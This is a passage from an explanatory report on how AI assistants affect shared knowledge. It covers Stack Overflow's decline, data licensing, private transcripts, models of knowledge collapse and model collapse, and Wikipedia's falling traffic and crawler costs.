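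Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, argues that the fall after 2022 can't be attributed to AI alone, given the earlier decline, the strike and the changes in AI policy. That is right for the whole period, but it doesn't invalidate the early estimate. The strike began just after del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data ended, and the complaints about moderation were years old by then, so neither explains why posting dropped so sharply in the months after ChatGPT's release. Moderation may still have made the drop larger, since a chatbot is more attractive to someone who expects other programmers to close their question.

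Gordon Burtch and colleagues estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks of ChatGPT's release, close to the other estimate, but found no comparable drop in Reddit communities that discuss programming. They attributed the difference to the stronger social ties on Reddit. Stack Overflow had deliberately kept conversation out of its pages so that readers could go straight to the answer. That made the archive more useful but may also have left people with little reason to visit once they could get an answer elsewhere.

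### Who stopped contributing

Stack Overflow needs newcomers to ask questions and experienced users to answer them, and researchers disagree about which group ChatGPT drove away. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by only about 8 percent, compared with about 22 percent for users with one to 100 earlier posts and 15 percent for those with more. Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp fall among new users. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

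Part of the disagreement may come from treating a first post as a sign of lasting membership. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports on a study by Junlei Du and colleagues of seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while committed regulars barely changed. People can keep arriving with a first question without staying long enough to start answering.

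Some of those who stayed changed roles. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) sorts users by what they posted in the year before ChatGPT. It counts people with at least ten posts as consumers if 80 percent or more were questions, and as producers if 80 percent or more were answers. In the following year, consumers asked fewer questions and wrote more answers, but askers accepted a smaller share of those answers. Producers asked as many questions as before, but more of them were about new topics. They wrote fewer answers, and askers accepted a larger share of them.

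The consumers were probably getting help from AI. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, answer 54,575 questions from the site, and found that consumers' answers had become more similar to the model's. AI had made it easier to write an answer, but not equally easy to write one that solved the problem. However, the two groups together make up only 3.4 percent of users, and the researchers compared each group with its own earlier trend, not with an unaffected site. The moderators' strike also took place during the study period and could explain some of the change.

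### Selling an open archive

Stack Overflow now does business with the AI industry, whose products drew questions away from its site. The page *A look back before we look forward* (2026) promotes "Stack Data Licensing" alongside advertising and a product that organises companies' internal knowledge. Replying to reports of the site's death in October 2026, its head of community wrote that AI developers use its content to train and improve their models, and that the company had launched a knowledge exchange for AI agents. The reply, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, also says that 64 percent of survey respondents visit less often for simple questions. The true share may be higher, because the company recruited respondents to its 2023 survey through its own sites, a method that misses people who have left altogether.

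Stack Overflow's text is under an open licence, but a customer can still have reason to pay for a fast and current feed, or to avoid a dispute over whether a model that never names its sources meets the licence's requirement to credit authors. However, the licence and the old data dumps weaken Stack Overflow's position as a seller. PPC Land judges that the company has far less bargaining power than Reddit, which also sells its users' posts, and that so few new questions add little to the value of the data.

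Contributors objected when the company announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Some deleted or defaced their own answers, and the site restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. It could restore the posts because authors can't revoke the licence, which also keeps the company from locking up old answers. Two months later the company stopped placing its data dumps on the Internet Archive, a public digital library. The text stayed under its open licence, but the dumps were the easiest way to get it, and users now had to log in, request a copy and agree not to use it to train a large language model.

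Some people quietly stop contributing when someone else profits from their work, and protests don't show how many. Better evidence comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free. In 2020 Unsplash released 25,000 of them as a dataset that companies could use for AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and colleagues, compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with others on the site. Those in the dataset left at a higher rate and uploaded new work more slowly, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. Programmers who answer questions for reputation may care less than photographers who earn a living from their pictures. The result suggests that data deals can discourage contributors, but it doesn't measure how much this deal reduced contributions to Stack Overflow.

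### A proposal to trade questions

If chatbots answer the easy questions but still fail on some hard ones, AI developers could send the hard ones to the forum. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat worked out such an exchange in *From Competition to Collaboration* (February 2026). The developer would get expert answers for improving its model, and the forum would get interesting questions. They cite research by Helic and Santos showing that Stack Overflow's questions have become harder as their number has fallen, which suggests that people already use the site for harder questions.

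No money changes hands. Fono and colleagues argue that volunteers who work for reputation and a sense of belonging might leave if they saw the forum earning money from their answers, and that a forum which depends on an AI company may start to serve it. The protests over the OpenAI deal fit the first concern. The exchange then runs in weekly rounds:

1. The developer collects questions on which its model seems unsure or wrong.
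2. It sends the forum up to 100 of them, and keeps the rest private so as not to reveal all its model's weaknesses.
3. The forum publishes up to 50, using its own rule, which the developer doesn't know.
4. People read and answer what the forum publishes.
5. The developer sees which questions the forum accepted and uses that to choose better ones later.

AI developers and forums benefit from different questions. The researchers measured a question's value to the AI developer by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the question's wording, and its value to the forum by views. Across five Stack Exchange sites and three small open models, the average correlation between the two was −0.06, so the questions that models predicted worst were no more popular than others.

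A developer that submits the questions its model scores as most surprising will see many rejected. It does better to multiply each question's value by its estimated chance of acceptance and choose the highest result. A question worth 10 with a 20 percent chance has an expected value of 2, while one worth 6 with a 50 percent chance has an expected value of 3, so the developer should send the second. In the simulation, the developer had no record of acceptances for the first 13 weeks, so it treated every question as certain to be accepted. It then updated its estimates every 13 weeks.

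The researchers simulated a year of rounds with real questions from July 2024 to July 2025. They compared each strategy with an ideal benchmark in which both sides share all their information and choose the questions together. The strategy that estimated acceptance achieved 51 to 63 percent of the benchmark for the developer and 58 to 70 percent for the forum. Submitting the most surprising questions achieved 38 to 50 percent for the developer and 25 to 31 percent for the forum. The forum would have done better with questions picked at random.

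These results show that two parties with different aims and private information can find questions that suit both. They don't show that the forum would recover, because nobody in the simulation answers anything. The simulation used questions that people had already chosen to post publicly, and the views those questions received there. Volunteers might be less willing to help with questions that a company submits to improve its product. A question may also be surprising only because it is badly worded, which the researchers assume is rare. Even at full capacity, 50 questions a week would add about 217 a month, a little over a fifth of the 969 that Stack Overflow received in September 2026.

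### Why the failure is undersupply

Fono and colleagues compare the situation to the tragedy of the commons. New contributions fell because the answers that AI developers copied helped to build a substitute for asking in public. This differs from the overuse of Hardin's pasture, since developers could copy every answer without leaving fewer for anyone else.

The asker's incentive resembles the herder's. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to the person asking, and a public thread is worth 1 to each of twenty later readers. Waiting and the risk of a rebuff subtract 5 from the asker's benefit on the forum, while getting the same answer from a chatbot subtracts only 1. The asker reasonably chooses the chatbot, gaining 9 instead of 5, and the twenty readers lose 20 between them. The answer stays in a private chat, where the AI company may learn from it but other programmers can't find it.

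The later readers can ask a chatbot too, so the thread may no longer be worth 1 to each of them. Losing the public copy may do very little harm when the question is common and a model answers it well, so a 99 percent fall in questions does not mean an equal fall in useful knowledge. The shortage is more serious for new software, which has no old answers. As KIberblick notes, it is an open question whether models can learn enough about new software from documentation and code alone.

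The site also shows signs of other failures. Answers that resemble a model's and that askers accept less often are a mild form of pollution, and the conditions on the data dumps are a step towards enclosure. Those conditions can't have started the decline in questions, because they came in 2024, after questions had fallen by more than half since ChatGPT's release. Limiting how much AI developers copy, or charging them for it, would not reverse the decline unless the rules or the money gave programmers a reason to ask and answer in public again.

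## AI assistants as private stores of shared knowledge

Suppose an update to a software library breaks a programmer's website, and the fix is to change one setting. If the programmer asks about it on Stack Overflow, anyone with the same problem can find the answer, another programmer can later point out that the fix has stopped working, and any AI developer can train a model on the exchange.

The programmer may instead use a coding assistant, a program that reads the code, suggests changes and often runs them. Nobody else sees this exchange. The record may disappear within weeks or go into a company's training data, depending on the account type and one privacy setting.

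### Where the fix ends up

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, keeps a transcript of each session on the user's machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. It also sends every prompt and response over the network, because the AI model runs elsewhere. If a user on a personal plan has the training setting on, Anthropic keeps the session for five years and can train new models on it. If the setting is off, Anthropic keeps it for 30 days. In that case, if the session was spent repairing a website, the fix may survive after a month only in the website's code, where nobody with the same problem is likely to look.

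Anthropic adopted this policy in 2025. Until then, it had stood out from its competitors by not training on these conversations, according to Heise's *Opt-out required*. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, has a separate setting for training on the user's full working environment.

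On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training AI models on data from personal plans of its assistant, Copilot, unless users opt out. It announced the change in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The data can include the suggestions a user accepts, the code around the cursor, file names and how the user moves through a project. GitHub does not train on stored private projects, but it may train on code from them that Copilot processes while the user is working.

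Grok, Meta AI and Google's Gemini also collect conversations to improve their responses, according to *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026). *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

Business customers get more protection. Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on their data by default, and GitHub excludes its business plans from the programme. A fix that someone finds at work is therefore less likely to help a stranger, whether through a public page or a future model.

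If a company does train on the session, training may adjust the model's weights so that a later user gets the right answer. But training doesn't turn the fix into a page that people can read, so that user can't see who found it, when, or whether anyone has since corrected it.

### Quasi-enclosure

In their 2026 essay *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham call this situation a quasi-enclosure, a term from Salomé Viljoen's work on data governance. The old public archive is still there, but new knowledge that people might have posted in public now goes into private stores. AI companies use that knowledge to build a club good, a service they can deny to anyone. For now the companies subsidise it, so the public still gets much of the benefit.

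Their argument uses four quantities:

- E is the energy that people put into knowledge work and into contributing the results.
- D is the dataset that this work produces.
- C is the commons score, the percentage of the content that is in the commons.
- M is the quality of the AI models that developers train on the data.

The energy people put into their work produces data that trains models. The models then change how much energy people have for that work, perhaps by helping them fix more bugs or by removing their reason to write answers. The commons score depends separately on where an assistant's transcripts go. Two equally good assistants could score differently if one sends its transcripts to a public archive and the other sends them to a company's servers.

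Suppose programmers record 100 fixes a day and publish 60 of them, so C, the published share, is 60 percent. With AI assistants, they record 300 fixes a day but publish only 15, so C falls to 5 percent. Models may improve because they have three times as much data to train on, but the public gets a quarter as many new fixes.

High and low values of E and C give four extreme scenarios:

| | Results mostly private (low C) | Results mostly public (high C) |
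|---|---|---|
| **High energy** | People can do more, but private organisations control the data | People can do more, and the results accumulate as public goods |
| **Low energy** | Skills wither, and AI depends on small groups of paid labellers | People lose skills, and the commons barely keeps going |

Vincent and Pham think the present is closest to high energy and low C. They suspect energy may even be rising, because people are building software they could not have built before. Almost everyone who uses a coding agent produces potentially useful data, while many visitors to Stack Overflow only read.

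Some people think it is fine for the old forums to decline, because an assistant answers immediately, fits the answer to the user's own code and never closes a question as a duplicate. Vincent and Pham accept much of this. They think one could argue that the present arrangement serves more people than the old one, and that an AI model is more useful to most users than a raw copy of Stack Overflow's archive.

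Vincent and Pham object that the arrangement is precarious, because a company can raise the price, cut off access or redirect the service to different customers. They imagine a company ending its $200-a-month consumer plan and selling only $100,000-a-month packages to managers who want to replace their workers. Stack Overflow's licence prevents its owner from doing the equivalent with answers already on the site.

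Competition would limit a single company's power to do this, since users could switch to another assistant, but it would not make transcripts public. Vincent and Pham propose voluntary sharing of transcripts, publicly funded computing to keep access cheap, and rules that let users export their data.

### When asking is cheaper than learning

Easy access to answers may also reduce the number of people who find things out for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, November 2026) studies this with a puzzle that Alan Rogers published in 1988. In the puzzle, copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning. But the world changes and copies go out of date, so copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than learners. By then the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

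In Le's version, people can learn a fact for themselves or ask an AI assistant. The main assumptions are:

- Knowledge consists of many separate facts, and each changes with probability u between one release of the assistant and the next.
- A correct answer is worth 1. Learning costs c and always gives the correct answer, while asking is free and gives the correct answer as often as the assistant is accurate.
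- People write down what they learned or were told, and the developer trains the next assistant on that text, together with some text that the assistant wrote directly.
- People move towards whichever option pays more.

Let f be the share of the training text that comes from people who learned for themselves. If copying is otherwise perfect, then

next accuracy = (1 − u) × [f + (1 − f) × current accuracy].

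The part in square brackets is the share of the text that was correct when people wrote it. Multiplying by 1 − u removes the facts that have changed since.

Someone who learns ends up with 1 − c, and someone who asks the assistant gets, on average, its accuracy. If accuracy is above 1 − c, more people ask, less fresh knowledge reaches the training data, and accuracy falls. If it is below, people go back to learning and accuracy rises. In the long run, accuracy therefore equals 1 − c, however well the assistant is designed.

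Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the effort of learning subtracts 0.3, 5 percent of facts change between releases, and the assistant writes none of the training text directly. Learners then get 0.70, and people who ask the assistant get an average equal to its accuracy. If half of the people kept learning, accuracy would settle at about 0.90, so some of them would stop learning and ask instead. If only 5 percent learned, accuracy would settle at about 0.49, and learning would be the better option. The two options are equally good when 12.3 percent learn, since 0.95 × [0.123 + 0.877 × 0.70] = 0.70. The average person then gets 0.70, the same as without the assistant. If the assistant wrote 30 percent of the training text, about 17.5 percent of people would have to learn to maintain the same accuracy.

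Suppose people can check the assistant's answers. Each check lowers their payoff by 0.05, and they learn the fact for themselves only when the assistant is wrong. Accuracy and the average payoff then both settle at 1 − 0.05/0.7, or 0.929. By the same equations, about 68 percent of people check and the rest ask without checking. Checkers have to learn from scratch only about 7 percent of the time, so about 5 percent of all people do, down from 12.3 percent without checking. Accuracy is still higher, because everything the checkers write is correct.

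With these numbers, checking helps as long as the effort it takes is less than 0.21. Programming should be a favourable case, since running the code is often an easy way to test a fix. Medical or legal advice may be much harder to check.

The result that nobody gains also depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. When Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6 and had the assistant write 30 percent of the text, accuracy settled at 0.81 and the average payoff at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the assistant. The people with the highest learning costs gained the most. Le tested these results in simulations, not with real users. The model also leaves out other ways for an assistant to improve, such as practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

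### Knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that AI assistants can erode the general knowledge their advice depends on. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a programming language works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as why one website is broken. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair one system, but may also add a little to general knowledge, for example by posting on Stack Overflow. An AI assistant that supplies the fix removes much of the reason to investigate. General knowledge then goes out of date because fewer people renew it, and in the paper's model, advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge.

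The harm depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls, which economists measure as an elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, halving the reward halves the effort, while at 4 it cuts the effort to one sixteenth. The model contains a trap only when the elasticity is above 4. In the trap, low general knowledge discourages effort, and low effort reduces knowledge further until none is left. A society that starts with enough knowledge can avoid this, unless the assistant becomes so accurate that the model no longer has a high-knowledge outcome.

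Below 4, a better assistant still lowers general knowledge, but that knowledge settles above zero. In either case, making the assistant more accurate eventually lowers long-run welfare. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator add noise to the assistant's advice. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first withhold all advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge. Better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare in their model.

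The two models differ in whether the assistant gets worse when people stop learning. Le's assistant does, because it learns from what people write, and its mistakes give them a reason to start learning again. This limits the damage, provided that people notice the mistakes and can still learn. In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, the assistant's accuracy about particular cases is set in advance and doesn't fall when general knowledge does, so there is no such correction, and people can end up worse off than if they had never had the assistant.

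Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique from July 2026, accept that people neglect the public benefits of their own learning. They make five objections to the rest of the argument:

- The division into two kinds of knowledge is fixed, although new technologies create new skills.
- AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins.
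- Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the trap depends, and it probably varies by field.
- People have raised similar alarms since Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory.
- No company has an incentive to make its own product less accurate.

The missing measurement is the most serious of these. Doctors and engineers may keep learning even when an assistant answers well, because they have licences, reputations and legal duties to protect, but someone who only wants a script to run may not. The history of false alarms is weaker evidence, as Kallel and El Louadi partly concede, because writing stored the results of reasoning, whereas AI can replace the reasoning itself.

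Acemoglu and colleagues had already considered AI-made knowledge in an extension of their model. A steady supply of it keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, but better advice still lowers general knowledge. But the extension holds that supply fixed as the assistant improves. If the supply grew quickly enough, as Kallel and El Louadi think it might, general knowledge could rise instead. Robbins objects in another reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, that the model has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want.

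Kallel and El Louadi also point out that fewer public posts may mean that knowledge has moved rather than been lost. The same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company documents. This shift would be evidence against knowledge collapse, but it is what Vincent and Pham call quasi-enclosure.

### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is a separate problem in which AI models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose knowledge, starting with whatever is rare. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a population in which 1 percent of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82 percent chance of including no red hats. A model trained on that sample would write only about blue hats, and if its output entered the next training set, red hats would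 be even rarer in that set.

Le measured this with simple word-prediction models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training only on the previous model's output, the training text contained 20 percent as many rare words as at the start. Replacing 10 percent of each generation's text with fresh human writing raised that to 49 percent, and replacing half raised it to 86 percent. When each generation also kept all the earlier text, the number of rare words did not fall.

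An archive does not keep a model up to date, though. In another experiment, Le trained a small language model on invented facts about where 2,000 people lived, and 40 percent of those facts changed with each generation. When 30 percent of the text was fresh, the model gave an outdated city for 8 percent of people if each generation started again from the original weights, and for 21 percent if it continued from the previous generation's weights. When all the text was fresh, the model gave an outdated city for at most 3 percent.

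Researchers broadly agree that replacing human data with a model's own output causes damage. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original data, adding fresh data or checking the output against the truth. Selecting text because it looks typical increases the damage. In one of Le's tests, this method preserved 5 percent of the rare words, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half of the text.

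Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Le cites some theoretical work in which even a small proportion of machine-written text can cause collapse, but in a 2026 position paper, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that inconsistent definitions and unrealistic assumptions distract from real threats. Le's experiments used models of at most 125 million parameters, far smaller than commercial assistants.

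Model collapse may also strengthen the companies that already hold human-written data. Burden and colleagues compare text from before 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive medical instruments need because it is less radioactive. Established companies have large stores of such text, including private messages and documents, and millions of users who rate their models' answers. As the public web fills with machine-written text, newcomers have more trouble finding comparable data.

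### Better models, smaller forums

AI models kept improving through 2026, while the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell to about a thousand a month. This refutes the simple forecast that models would soon get worse as the forums they learned from declined. It also shows that AI developers could keep improving models at programming for several years without many new public answers.

AI developers have sources of training data other than new public answers. Old answers remain available, and data from users' sessions can replace some of the new ones. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions after the company trained it on data from Microsoft employees. Developers can also train models on games, programs and mathematical proofs, where a computer can check the result without a new human answer.

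Vincent and Pham expect AI models to improve while the data behind them becomes private, so better models are not evidence against quasi-enclosure. Better models also don't refute Acemoglu and colleagues, because in their model the assistant's accuracy causes general knowledge to decline. The improvement does show that developers have so far avoided any model collapse severe enough to outweigh their other gains, but machine-written text could still be harmful.

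Le's prediction concerns the long run, and accuracy can be high at first because many people are still learning for themselves. A better test is whether assistants give outdated answers more often about subjects that change quickly and are hard to check. Part of that test would be how well they handle new software that has had little public discussion. If they handled it as well as older software, the loss of public answers would matter less for accuracy, but the companies that run the assistants could still raise the price of their answers or withdraw them.

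## Wikipedia and the cost of free reuse

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation, a US non-profit organisation, runs the servers and raises the money to pay for them. The encyclopedia has more than 300 active language editions and is one of the ten most visited websites. Its text has the same kind of licence as Stack Overflow's answers, so companies may copy and sell it on the same conditions. Wikipedia shows no advertisements and has no investors. It relies on its readers, some of whom donate and a few of whom start editing.

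### The cycle behind Wikipedia

*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) describes how search engines kept Wikipedia going for two decades. Editors wrote articles, Google showed them near the top of its results, and people clicked through to Wikipedia. Some of those readers became editors, and others donated after seeing the fundraising banners. Google benefited too, because Wikipedia's articles improved its search results. By 2008 most of Wikipedia's traffic came from Google. Google also donated more than $10 million to the Wikimedia Foundation over the years.

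In 2012 Google began showing facts from Wikipedia directly on its results page, so someone who only wanted a date no longer had to click through to the article. No contract required Google to send readers to Wikipedia or pay the Wikimedia Foundation.

Wikipedia supplies content to services that answer people's questions, and those services give people less reason to visit Wikipedia. If fewer visits lead to fewer editors, the articles get worse, and so do the services that depend on them. Dario Taraborelli called this problem the *paradox of reuse* in a 2015 conference talk, according to nmvg's *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*.

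Suppose Wikipedia has 10,000 editors, a fifth of them leave each year, and every million visits produce one new editor. It then needs 2 billion visits a year to replace the 2,000 who leave. If an answering service takes away 8 percent of the visits, only 1,840 new editors arrive each year, and the number of editors gradually falls to 9,200, also a loss of 8 percent. But with fewer editors, the articles may get worse and attract fewer readers. If every 1 percent fall in editors cuts visits by another 0.5 percent, the number of editors settles about 15 percent below its starting point.

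The harm to Wikipedia depends on which readers stop visiting as well as how many. Someone checking a film's release date is probably less likely to become an editor than someone who reads the whole article and notices a mistake. If AI services that answer questions mostly draw away the first kind of reader, Wikipedia could lose many visits but few editors.

### What crawlers cost

A page view costs the Foundation much more when the request has to travel to its core data centre. When someone opens an article, the nearest regional data centre stores a copy, called a cache, for the next reader. Requests go to the core if nobody in the region has opened the article for a while. When 1,000 people in a region read about the same footballer, perhaps one request reaches the core. When a crawler copies articles about 1,000 obscure villages, all 1,000 requests may reach it.

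Wikimedia Foundation staff reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Per page view, bots generated about three and a half times as much of that traffic as people did.

Crawlers also download pictures and videos. The bandwidth used for media files grew by 50 percent from January 2024, which Mueller and colleagues attribute largely to crawlers collecting images for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of 144 million free files. This growth left less spare capacity for sudden surges in traffic. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. A few of the Foundation's connections filled up for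 about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. People caused that surge, but the Foundation would normally have had the capacity to absorb it.

HaeB, a Wikipedia editor, replied that the Foundation was partly to blame. It offers dumps of Wikipedia's text, which spare the servers millions of separate requests, but it had offered no public dump of Commons media for more than a decade. Mueller answered that crawlers also take material available in dumps, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website. If she is right, a media dump would help researchers but not stop most of the crawling.

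The traffic has not kept growing at the pace of those years. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that page views by crawlers that identify themselves peaked at 5.9 billion in October 2023 and had fallen to 3.5 billion by March 2026. Page views by bots that don't identify themselves peaked later, at 4.5 billion in September 2025. Bots still account for about 35 percent of all page views, partly because people are reading less.

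Crawlers overuse the servers and not the articles, and the Foundation can add servers. A lasting loss of readers would be harder to fix.

### Fewer human readers

In May 2025 the Foundation noticed an unusual amount of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, and revised its system for detecting bots. The corrected figures showed that human page views over the previous few months were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller of the Foundation, quoted in FlowingData (2025), attributed the fall to generative AI and social media, and especially to search engines that answer questions directly.

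The decline has since steepened. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, human page views in the first five months of 2026 were on average 11.7 percent lower than a year earlier. The total for May, 12.4 billion, was the lowest since the Foundation began collecting these figures in 2015. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that daily visits fell 23 percent between March 2022 and March 2025.

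Search accounts for much of this. Its share of human traffic fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2025, and Tarkowski and Valdelli add that a 22 percent drop in visits from Google explains almost the whole decline. Those numbers don't fit together well, because if visits from everywhere else had stayed the same, the fall in search's share would mean that search visits had dropped by 39 percent. The figures probably cover different kinds of visit, but both show fewer people arriving from search.

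### The effect of Google's AI summaries

A drop in search visits could have many causes, from chatbots to changing tastes. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) tried to isolate the effect of one possible cause, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the ordinary links. Google began testing them on some US searches on 22 March 2024, released them to all US users on 15 May, and extended them to countries including India, Japan, Indonesia and Brazil on 15 August.

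The public figures don't show which country a Wikipedia reader is in, so the researchers compared languages instead. The February 2026 version of their paper compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, before and after 22 March 2024. They used difference-in-differences, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did for Stack Overflow, and estimated that the summaries had cut daily views of the English articles by about 15 percent. Articles about culture lost the largest share of their readers, and those about science and technology lost a much smaller share.

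That estimate depended heavily on comparing numbers of views instead of percentages. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. The average article in the other languages fell from about 153 to 133, a loss of 21. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221, which is 15 percent of 1,458. This assumes that without AI summaries, an English article would have lost the same number of views as an article with a tenth of its readers. In percentages, English fell by 16.6 percent and the other languages by 13.5 percent, so English views ended only about 4 percent lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the others.

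By September 2026 the researchers had produced a revised version with a different design. It measures monthly visits that come directly from search engines, compares English with German and then with French, and uses about half a million articles in each comparison. The model is

expected search visits = exp(article effect + month effect + β × English after launch).

The article and month effects serve the same purpose as the site and week effects in the Stack Overflow study, with a separate article effect for each language. The model multiplies its effects instead of adding them, so it compares percentage changes. For the German comparison, β was −0.0561, and e^−0.0561 is about 0.945, so search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45 percent relative to German. They fell by 4.82 percent relative to French. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

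The comparison assumes that search visits to the different editions would otherwise have followed parallel trends. A test with an imaginary launch date two months early found no significant effect, which supports that assumption. The result remains statistically significant if the trends diverged after the launch by up to 35 or 40 percent of the largest monthly change before it, which is a fairly narrow margin. A comparison with the Japanese edition showed a much larger fall of 16.5 percent, but it covers only a few months and a very different audience, so the researchers treat it as evidence of the effect's direction and not its size.

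*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. An average fall of 5 percent could still mean a large fall from searches that show a summary, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google shows summaries for only some searches. If a tenth of the relevant searches had a summary, those searches would have to send about half as many people as before to produce that average. This is close to a Pew Research Center finding, cited by Tarkowski and Valdelli, that people click about half as often when they see a summary.

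The loss of 100 million visits is less than 1 percent of the 12.4 billion human page views that all Wikipedias received in May 2026. The 100 million figure excludes other language editions and any further articles that visitors would have opened after the first. It also excludes losses to chatbots, because a chatbot that drew readers away from the English, German and French editions equally would not affect the comparison. The summaries therefore explain part of Wikipedia's decline, but the study can't show how much.

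### Editors and donations

The Foundation warned in 2025 that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports. The evidence for a loss of volunteers or donors is much weaker than the evidence for the fall in readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience encourages people to contribute to Wikipedia, but they did not measure editing. Tarkowski and Valdelli call the effect of AI on editors' activity more hypothetical.

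The Foundation had record revenue in the year to June 2025, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* puts the increase over the previous year at $20 million. In December 2026, a donation appeal in Britain drew complaints because the Foundation had $328 million in reserves, as International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports. The Foundation replied that it still needs readers' support to pay for infrastructure, security and automated traffic.

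Wikipedia's healthy finances weaken the claim that crawlers have already put it in financial danger. The paradox of reuse could still hold, because donors may keep giving out of habit long after they begin visiting less, and a reserve doesn't recruit editors.

### What companies buy from Wikimedia Enterprise

The Foundation already charges some of its heaviest users through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service announced in 2021 that sells companies a feed of Wikipedia's content. The licence lets anyone use the text, so customers pay for speed, high volume and a contractual guarantee of service. They also get the articles in a form that is easier for programs to use, with tables and references separated out, and scores that estimate how far an article's sources can be trusted.

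Google was the first paying customer. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) names Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the companies with paid deals. Smaller customers include the search engine Ecosia and the French AI developer Pleias. The service had 13 commercial customers in June 2025, including some that were on trial or paid in kind.

Wikimedia Enterprise reported these results for the two years to June 2025:

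| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Expenses | $3.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Profit or loss after tax | −$0.4 million | $3.9 million |

Enterprise's revenue for 2024–25 was 4 percent of the Foundation's total, which implies a total of about $207 million. Even if all of Enterprise's sales growth counted towards the $20 million increase that Beutler Ink reports, it would make up only about a quarter of that increase.

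The Foundation makes the decisions, reviews customers for risks to human rights, and tells its board of trustees in advance about large, unusual or risky agreements. Editors help choose some of the trustees, but contracts don't need editors' approval under this procedure, and customers may remain anonymous. Since May 2025 a formal policy has limited Enterprise to 30 percent of the Foundation's revenue, so that most of the money keeps coming from small donors. If other income stayed the same, Enterprise revenue could grow to about $85 million, ten times its present level, before reaching that limit.

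### A fair charge or an enclosure

The case for Enterprise is that donors who give a few pounds to keep an encyclopedia running should not have to pay to supply data to some of the world's richest companies. Enterprise resembles the private toll roads that Rose described. Unlike the owners of those roads, the Foundation faces no limit on what it charges, but a company that finds the price too high can still use the free version.

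It is unclear whether the charge recovers the full cost of crawling. The $4.4 million in expenses is the cost of running the paid service and excludes what crawlers cost the free one. Companies that take the most from the free servers may also pay nothing. Enterprise maintains in its own report that its contracts have reduced the burden of crawling, but it gives no figure.

Khattar and Kostakis argue that the deals come "uncomfortably close to enclosure". In their view, volunteers supply the raw material and AI companies keep the profits. They also fear that a Foundation dependent on a few large customers would start to put their interests first, because those customers could threaten to leave. They get part of the history wrong. They describe the Foundation as pursuing such deals only after co-founder Jimmy Wales urged AI companies to pay in November 2025, but Enterprise had been operating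 for nearly four years by then.

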